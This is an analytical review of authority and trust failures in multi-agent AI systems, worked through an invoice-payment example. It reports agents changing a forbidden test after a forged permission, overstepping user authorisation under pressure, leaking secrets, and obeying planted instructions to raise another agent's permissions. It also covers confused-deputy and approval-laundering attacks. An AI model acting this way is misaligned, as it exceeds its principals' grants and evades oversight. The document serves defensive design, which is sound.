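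The "paradox" is that trust is supposed to improve teamwork but also increases exposure. The evidence that it improves teamwork is thin. The success rates that the paper quotes for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its exposure rates. In many scenarios the seeker's goal is to obtain the secret, so success and leakage may be nearly the same event.

The finding that exposure rises is better supported, but it concerns how the custodian responds to instructions, since telling it that it trusts Jay very much is close to telling it to share more with Jay. Xu and colleagues also describe higher trust as loosening the custodian's disclosure check and adding detail to its answers. To the extent that their software did this, the rise in exposure was built in. Because no user or document made the same requests, the study can't show whether the custodian favoured another agent over other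 sources.

The default setting is more informative about ordinary behaviour. Between 22% and 42% of chains in AgentScope disclosed too much in this setting, even though the custodians' prompts often told them to keep the information secret. Requests that were urgent or outside the normal task were riskier than average, with an OER of 0.41, compared with 0.20 for scenarios in which the seeker impersonated someone.

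### Agents that checked what their peers told them

Newer models behaved differently in a setting where they could check. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software-repair tasks. Each contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents were instructed not to change the test, so an honest agent had to stop or report the problem.

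Zhang varied what the agent was told about others' behaviour. Some prompts said that another agent had changed the test, with or without a penalty. Others included a forged message in which the principal appeared to permit the change. This table totals the episodes across all three models and three combinations of instructions and tools.

| What the agent was told | Episodes | Episodes in which it changed the test |
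|---|---|---|
| Nothing about peers or permission | 46 | 0 |
| A peer changed the test and nobody penalised it | 53 | 0 |
| A peer changed the test and someone reversed the change | 51 | 0 |
| The principal has given permission (forged) | 52 | 3 |

No agent followed its peer's example. Sol committed two of the three violations that came after a forged permission, both when it had unrestricted editing tools. Gemini committed the third and undid the change on its next turn. Fable never changed the test, and in its reasoning it rejected the forged permission because of its source.

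With only 104 peer episodes, zero violations is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%, assuming the episodes were all alike. The stricter set of instructions also told agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorisation, so those runs partly measure obedience to that instruction. The other set left it out, and agents still ignored the peer's example in all 30 episodes, but they had been plainly told not to modify the tests.

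Zhang then put agents in teams of three, with a shared code repository and a message board. Across 42 team runs, one agent usually posted a diagnosis, and the others opened the relevant file to check it before endorsing it or changing course. In one run, Sol reported the contradictory test, Fable inspected it before escalating to a human, and Gemini inspected it again before finishing. Zhang gives no figure for how often agents checked.

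The diagnosis was also easy to check, because every agent could open the same file. The payment agent in the invoice example has no such evidence to check, because it sees only requests from the other agents.

### Claimed rank and divided responsibility

The forged permission worked better than the peer's example, which suggests that a claim of authority is more dangerous. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims on a larger scale. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, turns laws and security standards into 847 rules that software or a model judge can check. It places agents in simulated companies where breaking a rule makes a task easier. An auditor examines each agent's actions, so an agent that finishes the task by skipping a required step still fails on compliance.

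Pressure from a supposed senior executive was the most effective way to make agents break rules, cutting their rate of compliance by an average of 48.8 percentage points across six models. Compliance fell by 20.7 points for Claude 3.5 and 65.2 for DeepSeek-V3. Deadlines cut compliance by 34.7 points on average, and appeals to sympathy by 28.8. The pressure came from simulated humans, so these figures do not measure deference to other agents, but they do show what might happen if an agent presented its own request as an order from a senior executive.

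Zhao and colleagues also compared different ways of organising the agents, using GPT-4o throughout and combining authority with urgency.

| Organisation | Framework | Tasks completed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | ReAct | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Agents that debate decisions | ChatDev | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Agents with fixed roles and procedures | MetaGPT | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| Hierarchy | AutoGen | 96.8% | 38.5% |

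They attribute AutoGen's low compliance to "responsibility diffusion". One agent writes a database query, another collects the result, and neither considers whether the company may use the data that way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a similar risk in long chains of agents. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a harmful request can pass down the whole chain because each agent treats it as somebody else's decision.

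The comparison is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because the frameworks differ in their built-in prompts and procedures as well as their structure. The researchers kept those differences on purpose. Having several agents cannot be the whole cause, since the debating agents complied almost as often as the single agent. A direct test would keep the prompts the same and vary only how much of the task and the rules each agent could see.

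Messages without any special rank can also draw the strongest models away from the user's instructions. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) took tasks that agents could complete and added a message from someone other than the user that contradicted those instructions. In one case, the user had chosen a new password and a contact emailed to suggest a different one. Across 16 models, such messages made agents fail 42.2% of the tasks they would otherwise have passed. This failure rate reached 73.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

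The user's own instruction gave these agents the information they needed to refuse. The senders were also people from the user's records, not AI agents. This looks more like the missing sender check than special trust in peers. The agent acts on a plausible request without checking whether the sender is allowed to change the task.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments asked agents to do different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Xu and colleagues measured whether an agent would share a secret after being told how far to trust the person asking. Zhang measured whether an agent would copy a forbidden act, and then whether it would check a technical claim. The agent holding the secret in Xu's study had its tools switched off and could not look anything up, while Zhang's agents could open the file.

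The rules also differed in clarity. "Do not modify the tests" prohibits exactly what the peer had done, so an agent can obey it without forming a view of other agents. The custodians had to judge how much information a task required, and their prompt contained both instructions to keep information secret and encouragement to trust. Most real handoffs are probably more like the custodians' case, since few companies write a rule for every fact that one agent might ask another to reveal.

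The two studies also used different models. Llama-3-8B was the most sensitive model in the Trust Paradox, and there is little reason to expect Claude Fable 5.1 to behave like it. But newer models don't fully explain the difference. Lia and Dipta also tested Fable 5.1, the same model that scrutinised a forged permission about a test. Its success rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0% when they combined contradictory messages with planted instructions, off-limits apps and software faults.

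Of the three explanations, a fixed disposition to favour other agents has the weakest support. Prompts clearly affect deference, both when they encourage trust and when they forbid treating a peer's behaviour as permission. The sender check was missing from all these experiments, since none gave the model an authenticated record of who had sent a message and what that sender could authorise. No one has yet measured how much deference such a record would remove. An experiment to measure this would compare responses to the same request from a user, a document and an agent, under both neutral and cooperative prompts, with and without the record.

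### Scoring each message for trustworthiness

One response is to filter messages before an agent reads them. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built A-Trust, which scores messages using attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives different weights to different parts of its input. Attention is divided among many components called heads, and the researchers found that untrustworthy and ordinary messages produced different patterns across them.

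A-Trust passes each message through a language model and records the average weight that each attention head gives it. Six small statistical classifiers then each estimate the probability that the message fails on one criterion: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or quality of writing. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message.

In tests with four kinds of attack and three team structures, A-Trust caught 77–90% of malicious messages, while GPT-4o caught only 50–68% when asked to rate them. A-Trust also flagged 7–10% of messages when there was no attack. Its weakest dimension was factual accuracy. The classifier alone caught 91% of false messages but wrongly flagged 33% of the others, so the researchers sent uncertain cases to a second model that could search the web.

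When malicious messages are rare, a filter with an 8% false-alarm rate can block far more honest messages than malicious ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are malicious and the filter catches 8 of them. It will also block about 79 of the 990 honest messages, so only 8 of the 87 blocked messages, or 9%, are malicious. Gong and colleagues estimated that blocking does more good than harm only if at least 66% of the blocked messages are wrong when agents are writing database queries, and at least 94% when they are answering one set of questions. Removing a correct message lowered the receiving agent's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

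A company could instead use a high score to trigger a check, which would waste some time but lose no information. Even then, A-Trust would miss many of the failures in the invoice example. "The user has approved this payment" is clear, relevant and well written, and a web search can't show whether it is true. The score is based on the text and doesn't measure the sender's authority. If an earlier summary has dropped a warning that nobody verified the approval, that warning can't affect the score.

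A-Trust also keeps a record of each agent and removes any agent if the filter has flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. In the experiments, this rule found every malicious agent and removed no honest ones, but the malicious agents attacked persistently. An agent that sends one message per query could send 19 honest messages and then one fraudulent payment request, and only 5% of its messages would be flagged. He and colleagues call this tactic trust camouflage and argue that the message filter would stop the fraudulent request, but they did not test the tactic.

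### Widening an agent's authority as its reputation grows

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents with better reputations more freedom. A company could then start an unfamiliar agent on small jobs and spend less on supervision as the agent builds a good record. But an agent has little to gain from behaving badly on small jobs, so its record there may not predict how it will behave on larger ones.

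Suppose an agent earns a $10,000 limit by handling fifty small payments correctly, and then diverts $9,000. The proposal has two defences that deal with the money directly. An agent must place a deposit in escrow before it starts work, and it forfeits the deposit if it loses a dispute. Automatic "circuit breakers" cancel an agent's permissions when its reputation falls sharply or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour.

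The circuit breaker limits later losses but can't recover a payment that has already gone. The deposit has to be large enough to deter the first theft. If someone is certain to catch the agent in time, cheating pays its owner when

G > B + R

where G is the gain from cheating, B is the deposit, and R is what the lost reputation was worth. Suppose that B is $500 and R is $1,000. A $9,000 theft is then well worth it, and the company would have to raise the deposit above $8,000 or keep the agent's limit below $1,500. The position is worse if discovery is slow. Once the period for disputes has passed, the deposit is no longer at stake, and only the agent's reputation suffers.

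Another part of the proposal offers better protection by reserving standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, an agent receives permission only for the current task and only until it ends, with human approval where appropriate. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so a spotless record alone would not entitle an agent to make a large one. The company would also need to limit the total transferred, because an agent could otherwise split $9,000 into thirty $300 payments that each look routine.

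The remaining incentive is weaker if an agent's owner can abandon a damaged name and register a new one. R is then at most the cost of building a new record, which is low if fifty small honest jobs are enough and those jobs are profitable anyway. The owner can also prepare several identities in advance and have them give one another good reviews, which is known as a Sybil attack.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* lists Sybil attacks among its threats and recommends that every agent sign its messages with a digital identifier. Signatures prevent one agent from impersonating another, but they don't stop one owner from holding twenty identifiers. Preventing this requires someone to link each agent to a company or person and carry bad records over to that owner's other agents. Without this link, the safest policy is to give every newcomer very little authority, which penalises honest newcomers. Even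 with it, an owner can form another company, though that takes more time and money than creating another account.

A competitor might also lower an honest agent's reputation score by reporting false failures, and an automatic circuit breaker would then cancel the agent's permissions in the middle of its work. Updating scores more slowly would reduce this risk but leave dishonest agents active for longer. The company can avoid part of this dilemma by using reputation to set how often it inspects an agent's work and the user's grant to set what the agent may do. A payment agent with a thousand perfect transactions would then face fewer spot checks, but its limit for this invoice would still be $2,000.

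## How permissions reach agents that were never granted them

The payment agent's own limit is $10,000, so the user's $2,000 limit protects the company only if the payment agent applies it. If the agent checks a request only against its own limit, it becomes a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers.

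### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file where it would write debugging information. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so they let it write to its own directory, where it kept a statistics file. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

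Hardy argued that having the compiler check file names would not have solved the problem. The directory contained other sensitive files, some users had good reasons to send output there, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for every new file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first but became unsafe when the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission for another purpose. Similarly, if a company raises a payment agent's limit from $2,000 to $10,000 to serve another department, every existing way of requesting a payment becomes more dangerous, although nobody has changed any of them.

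The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, and it could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare's first repair let it choose between them for each file. But some programs needed more than two sources, and other things besides files needed protecting. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and give their holder permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

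### The conditions, and a $9,000 request

A confused-deputy failure has three conditions:

1. The requester lacks permission for an action.
2. The deputy has that permission.
3. The deputy acts on its own permission without checking whose authority the request carries.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, represent permissions as a set R of pairs, each linking a party to something it may use. In that notation, the first two conditions are

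(requester, resource) ∉ R and (deputy, resource) ∈ R

Ordinary software can look these up. The remaining condition is harder to test because it depends on whose instruction led to the action, so the same payment can be legitimate or a violation. Siu and colleagues define a function that would identify which of its inputs an agent was following, but they present it as an ideal. In practice, someone has to infer this from the workings of a neural network.

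Suppose the intake agent reads an invoice for $9,000 and asks the payment agent to pay it. The intake agent cannot make payments itself, and the user authorised no more than $2,000. An ordinary system might check the request like this.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the request really come from the intake agent? | Yes |
| Is the request in the right format? | Yes |
| May the payment agent use the payment tool? | Yes |
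| Is $9,000 within the payment agent's $10,000 limit? | Yes |
| Is $9,000 within the user's grant? | Nobody checks |

The bank receives a valid instruction from an agent entitled to give it, and pays. Everyone may have acted honestly, since the supplier may really be owed $9,000.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which the user granted even less. The user asks an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but one email requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent uses a valid credential to make the payment.

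The paper also lists three differences from the operating-system version of the problem. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance, so it may refuse a request one day and accept it the next. Authority is spread across people, companies, agents and services, and perhaps none of them has a record of the whole chain. The harmful request can be a sentence in an email or document, whereas Hardy's customer had to enter a file name in a field meant for file names.

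Language models are especially prone to this failure because, as Reid and colleagues point out, developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions. The surrounding software can make it worse. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, inserts the results of background sub-agents into the conversation as user messages. The receiving model has little reason to suspect that the user didn't write them.

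Common tools for building agents also leave out the last check in the table unless a developer adds it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call, such as the amount or the recipient, are authorised. A format check can reject an amount that is not a number, but it has no basis for rejecting a number that is too high.

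Relying on the model to notice that an action is unauthorised is risky, particularly with cheaper models. Mellafe Zuvic cites a test of 27 models in which planted instructions presented an unauthorised action as part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of cases on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

Mellafe Zuvic built a program called ScopeGate to make the missing check. It sits between the model and its tools and refuses any call that breaks the operator's rules, including limits on amounts and lists of permitted recipients. It refused all 48 calls designed to get past it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could adapt after each refusal. But if the operator sets the maximum at $10,000, ScopeGate will allow the $9,000 payment unless someone gives it the $2,000 limit for this task.

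### Requests that resemble a confused deputy

Suppose the invoice is for $1,800 and the intake agent passes the user's request on. The intake agent cannot pay anything itself, so if "requester" meant whichever agent sent the message, every delegated payment would meet the first two conditions. The relevant authority is the user's, and the user's grant covers this payment. The payment agent can check the grant and pay. If it pays without checking, the result is the same only because the amount is within the grant, and it would also have paid $9,000.

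A signed request can be authorised and still be wrong. For example, the ledger agent might overlook an earlier payment and sign a request to pay an $1,800 bill that the company has already settled. An agent that pays it is mistaken but not a confused deputy, because the user authorised one payment of that size. If the ledger agent instead signed a message stating that the user had approved $9,000, a payment agent that relied on that message would be a confused deputy, because the ledger agent has no authority to raise the user's limit.

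Reid and colleagues describe a variant in which an agent without a permission creates an agent that has it and delegates the action to that agent. For example, the intake agent might be unable to make payments but able to start a sub-agent and choose its tools. The deputy here is the software that creates agents, which hands out the payment tool without checking whether the intake agent's task includes making payments.

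The software should compare a sub-agent's permissions with what the principal has authorised for the task, which may differ from the parent agent's own list of tools. For example, an orchestrator that reads many untrusted documents is safer without a payment tool, but it can still give a specialist agent the user's authority to make a payment of $1,800. Forbidding sub-agents from having any tool that their parent lacks would be too strict, because it would prevent this delegation.

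*Harness Engineering* reports that OpenCode's sub-agents inherit only the rules that deny something to the parent. A ban on editing files therefore carries over, but a requirement to ask a human first might not. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an audit of what agents in such systems can do, lists one such difference, in which OpenCode's main agent must ask before reading one type of settings file but its exploration agent does not have to. By default, sub-agents cannot create further sub-agents, which at least keeps the chain of agents short.

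### Approvals that sub-agents inherit

Coding agents often ask a person before they run a command, and the person can approve it once or for all later uses. If the agent then hands the work to a sub-agent, it may be unclear whether the approval still applies. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The settings allowed the main session to run one harmless script, which added a line to a file, but gave the sub-agent no approval of its own. The prompt told the main session to have the sub-agent run the script and not to run it itself.

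The sub-agent ran the script in 18 of 19 valid runs (94.7%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 99%). The experiment involved no attack. Claude Code recorded which agent was making the call but did not check whether it was the agent that had the approval.

Whether this was a failure depends on Wang's stipulated rule that an approval covers only the agent and session that received it, unless the operator's settings explicitly extend it. Wang calls this a research assumption and does not claim that it follows from what Claude Code shows its users. The obvious objection is that the settings allowed this script and the prompt asked for this delegation, so the person got what they requested. Some inheritance also appears to be part of the product's design. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that when the parent agent is in one of several permissive modes, its mode overrides the sub-agent's.

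The rule is easier to defend when an approval is broad. Suppose an employee approves all payments to one supplier while working with an agent that has checked the accounts. A sub-agent that has read only a fraudulent email could use the same approval, though the employee never had a chance to consider what that sub-agent knew. In the experiment, the approval covered a single fixed script, so it mattered much less which agent ran it.

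The 94.7% therefore measures how often one product, running one model, let a sub-agent use its parent's approval when the prompt required delegation. It does not estimate how often inherited approvals cause harm. Wang also reports that summaries of earlier sessions leaked into later runs, so the 19 runs were not fully independent and the confidence interval may be too narrow.

Wang then built an approval token that ties each approval to a particular agent and session as well as a command. When Wang replayed the recorded runs, the token blocked all 18 inherited approvals. It also blocked three new live attempts, but none of those sessions finished its task. Nobody had issued a token to the sub-agent, and Wang did not test whether the system could let a legitimate delegation through, so a system that refused every sub-agent would have produced the same results.

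The token also could not detect what an approved command did once it ran. In two other groups of 20 runs, Wang tested approved commands with side effects that their text did not mention. In one group, all 20 runs failed with or without the token. In the other, the token reduced failures from 9 to 8.

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper that uses the same term, explains this limit. The researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened after the approval. Forty records omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing a file or using the network. The number fell to 17 when the researchers accounted for what each type of command normally does, and to 13 when they also used project information available before the decision. They prove that if two runs produce identical records but one should be allowed and the other refused, no rule based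 only on the record can decide both correctly.

In a test of 17 workflows, predicting a command's effects and adding them to the record cut the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. But it also led the system to ask for another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including 9 in which the run had no kind of effect beyond those a reader could infer from the command. Reid and colleagues note that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, so reviewers could give a more complete record less attention.

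### Agents that change one another's settings

Coding agents often keep their permissions in settings files on the user's computer, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit those too. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that planted instructions could make one coding agent give another on the same machine more freedom by changing its settings. The second agent could then do the same for the first.

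In response to an earlier attack by Rehberger, some developers had already stopped their agents from changing their own settings, but this did not prevent a different agent from changing them. In September 2025, Rehberger considered the problem exploitable with the tools and default settings of the time, and called for better isolation between agents and safer defaults.

The agent that edits the file is a confused deputy, because it uses its own access to the file for someone who has no right to change the other agent's permissions. The effects last longer than those of a single bad payment because the changed setting stays in force until somebody restores it. If the payment agent's $10,000 limit were in a file that the intake agent could edit, one fraudulent email could raise the limit for every later invoice. A company can prevent this by keeping the limit where no agent can change it,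 such as at the bank, or by running each agent in an isolated environment.

### Permitted steps that break a rule together

A group of agents can also break a rule without any of them exceeding its permissions. Suppose a company requires a manager's signature before it pays one supplier more than $5,000 in a day. Payment agents in two departments each pay the supplier $3,000, and neither knows about the other. Each payment is validly authorized, so neither agent is a confused deputy, but together the payments break the rule.

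Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this a context-fragmented violation. They define it by two conditions:

Verify(aₖ, Gᵢ) = ALLOW for every action aₖ

Verify(S, G_global) = BLOCK

Here Gᵢ is what the agent taking the action knows, S is the whole sequence of actions, and G_global is everything the agents know between them. Each step looks acceptable to the agent that takes it, but somebody with all the information would stop the sequence.

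In one example, a research agent records that it has fixed a bug in "Titan", the codename of a secret project. A marketing agent, whose job includes keeping customers informed, reads the entry and mentions the Titan fix in an email to customers. Only the research department's records show that the name is confidential.

Wu and Gong prove that the marketing agent cannot reliably detect this alone. To the agent, an entry about a secret project can look exactly like an entry about a public one, so any check that uses only the agent's own information must treat them alike. The agent could avoid violations by refusing or asking whenever it was unsure, but that would delay a lot of permitted work.

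Researchers tested eight models on 200 workflows, 160 of which broke a rule. Each agent knew only its own department's policies. Violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. More capable models did not always have lower rates. The rate was 83.8% for the full GPT-5.4 and 21.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All these models are now several versions old.

Missing information seems to explain much of the difficulty. A simple rule-based program with access to every department's policies and data labels agreed with the benchmark's answers in 98.5% of cases. The agreement is this high partly because Wu and Gong wrote both the rules and the test cases, and a real company's policies would be less tidy.

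Wu and Gong's solution, Distributed Sentinel, places a small program beside each agent. When data leaves a department, the program attaches a signed label that points to its source. Before a marketing agent emails information from the research department, its program queries that department's program, which returns only a yes or no on whether the information may leave the company. The label stays attached when a model rewrites the text. Wu and Gong use "semantic laundering" to mean that restrictions on sharing are lost when text is rewritten, while Romanchuk and Bondar use the term for unsupported claims that gain credibility.

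With this system in place, violation rates for the eight models fell to between 3.1% and 6.2%. In a separate comparison of detection methods, it caught 96% of the violations, and 93% of the workflows it blocked were real violations. Those figures overstate its performance because the test contained four times as many violations as permitted workflows. They imply that the system blocked about 11 of the 40 permitted workflows. As with the A-Trust filter, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real violations in a company where most work is legitimate.

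A yes-or-no query suits a rule about one piece of information, such as whether a project's name is confidential. But the answer under the $5,000 rule depends on what other agents have already spent. The two payment agents would need a shared running total, and the software would have to reserve each amount before paying it. Otherwise both agents could read a total of zero at the same moment and make their payments.

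### How well agents keep to limits given in words

An agent can also exceed its authority at the first step, by going beyond what its own user asked for. If no software enforces the user's $2,000 limit, the company depends on how well agents respect limits given in words. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called AuthorizationBench to measure how well agents respect such limits.

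One study expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has an "authorization contract" that sets out the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions would fall outside the instruction. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post the user's code there under the user's name. The test environment did not block forbidden actions, so only the agent's own judgement could prevent them. The agent could also put questions to a simulated user.

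Zhang and colleagues ran four recent models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. Agents that finished the task overstepped in 19.1% of runs, so finishing the task is a poor indicator of whether an agent stayed within its instructions.

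The table gives the main comparisons. The rows on harm and on pressure use matched pairs of tasks.

| Comparison | Overstepped | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from overstepping | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure | Planted malicious instruction: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

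The difference between planted instructions and ordinary pressure is statistically significant. A company that screened out every malicious email would still have agents that overstep under ordinary pressure. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance, so there is little sign that agents hold back mainly when the stakes are high.

Zhang and colleagues read too much into the average when they remark that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. The tasks came from known failures and the researchers built pressure into them, so routine work may go wrong less often. However, the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it misses any others an agent takes.

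Agents that consulted the user overstepped less, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. They may have asked more often when the boundary was easy to see. The simulated user also refused every request to go outside the instruction, while a busy person might approve such a request without reading it.

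The benchmark involved one agent working directly for one user. If the intake agent in the invoice example is unsure about a $9,000 bill, it can ask the user in the same way. The payment agent receives requests only from other agents, so if it doubts that the user approved the amount, it can only ask the agent that sent the request.

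## Limiting authority at each step of delegation

The payment agent could check a doubtful amount itself if it held a copy of the user's grant that no intermediate agent could have enlarged. Designers can ensure this through scope attenuation, a rule that authority must shrink or stay the same each time one party passes it to another.

### The subset rule

Let Aᵢ be the set of actions that the i-th party in a delegation chain may take, with the user as party 0, and let T be the set of actions that fall within the task. Scope attenuation requires that

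Aᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ T

at every step. The task matters because delegators usually have more authority than a job needs. The user may be entitled to pay any supplier, but has asked the agents to pay one bill. Aᵢ₋₁ is the delegator's authority at the moment of the action, which may be less than it was when the task began. If the user cuts the limit from $2,000 to $1,000 while the agents are working, the payment agent's limit should fall too.

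The payment agent also has its own $10,000 limit, and for this task it may do only what both limits allow. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule for combining two sets of limits. A scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and forbidden combinations of actions X. Combining two scopes gives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

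An agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes but must follow the prohibitions in either, so an agent further down the chain cannot remove a prohibition imposed higher up.

In the invoice example, suppose the user gives the grant to the intake agent, which can't make payments, and the intake agent passes a narrower grant to the payment agent.

| Field | User's grant to the intake agent | Intake agent's grant to the payment agent | What would break the rule |
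|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Any supplier in the company's register | The supplier on the invoice, at its registered account | An account number found only in an email |
| Amount | Up to $2,000 | Up to $1,800 | $9,000 |
| Invoice | Any one invoice | Number 4417 only | Number 4417 and a second bill |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on Friday | Noon today | Next Monday |
| Further delegation | One more step | None | The payment agent hands the grant to a sub-agent |

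Ordinary software can compare two amounts or two dates, but checking the payee is harder because the software has to know which accounts belong to registered suppliers. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) acknowledge in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* that deciding whether one limit is narrower than another depends on the subject matter.

The rule also compares each grant only with the one above it, so several grants can each pass the check but together exceed the limit. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a holiday, and the coordinator gives $1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. If the coordinator also gave $1,500 each to the agents booking hotels, restaurants and local transport, every grant would be within $5,000, but the total would be $6,000. Similarly, the intake agent could issue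 two grants, each for one invoice. Preventing this requires a shared running total, as does the daily limit on payments to one supplier.

### How OAuth records a chain of agents

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program gets a token from an authorisation server and shows it to the service it wants to use. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, added a way to swap one token for another, which suits a chain of agents. For the invoice, it could work like this:

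1. The user authorises the intake agent, and the server issues a token that names the user as the person the agent is acting for.
2. The intake agent sends this token to the payment agent along with the task.
3. The payment agent presents two tokens to the server. The subject token shows whom the request is for, and the actor token shows that the payment agent is the one asking. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
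4. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new one, with the user as the subject and the payment agent as the current actor. The entry for the payment agent can contain another entry for the intake agent, and so on back along the chain.
5. The payment service reads the new token and decides whether to pay.

An auditor could now see who acted for whom. However, under the standard, services must decide whether to allow a request using only the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The server's policy determines the new token's permissions. If the user's token allowed "payments", the server may issue the payment agent a token that also allows "payments", which records the whole chain without reducing anyone's authority.

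The record may also be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain across several exchanges. Their draft proposes six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose.

A company can still enforce the subset rule with OAuth by setting its server to narrow permissions at every exchange. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can express more detailed limits than the single word "payments". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, assesses OAuth favourably for agents that work inside one organisation while the user waits. OAuth is less suitable when agents cross between organisations or keep working long after the user has left. Each narrowing also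 requires a request to the server, and two organisations may not share one.

### Narrowing a token without contacting its issuer

A capability token specifies what its holder may do and under what limits. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but producing the code without the key, or recovering the key from the code, is infeasible.

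Suppose the payment service has a secret key K. In simplified form, the signatures on a token for the invoice would be

s₀ = H(K, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "amount ≤ $2,000")

s₂ = H(s₁, "invoice = 4417")

where H(key, message) is the keyed hash. Each signature serves as the key for the next one. The intake agent receives the token number, the first restriction and s₁. To narrow the token, it adds the invoice restriction, computes s₂ and passes everything on except s₁. The payment agent eventually presents the token to the payment service, which starts from K, recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with s₂. If they match, the service checks that the payment satisfies every restriction.

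To delete the invoice restriction, the payment agent would need s₁, which it has never seen and can't calculate from s₂. Adding "amount ≤ $10,000" would achieve nothing because the $2,000 restriction would still apply. The token can therefore only become narrower, even if an attacker controls the payment agent's model. This doesn't protect the company from the intake agent, which still has its own wider token.

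A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the token could be valid only with a recent statement from the company's accounts service that invoice 4417 is unpaid. Besides limiting the payment agent's authority, this requires the other service to check a fact before the money moves.

Macaroons have two weaknesses that matter for agents. Checking their signatures requires K, and anyone who knows K can also forge tokens. Newer formats such as Biscuit use public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the owner of the private key can produce. A basic macaroon also works for whoever holds it, so if an injected instruction made a model reveal its token, the attacker would gain the token's authority.

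Subramanian and Sengupta propose tying each token to one agent's private key. The service sends the agent a random string, which the agent signs to prove its identity. A separate module holds the keys, so they never enter the text that the model reads and can't leak from there. The module will still sign for a deceived agent, so the limits in the token remain necessary.

### Three authorisation systems for agents

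Three systems from 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents: AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*), Bounded Agents (Muruaga, 2026), and the Agent Identity Protocol (Prakash, 2026, *AIP*). In all three, the model proposes actions and ordinary software decides whether to allow them. In the table, a session is one continuous run of a task.

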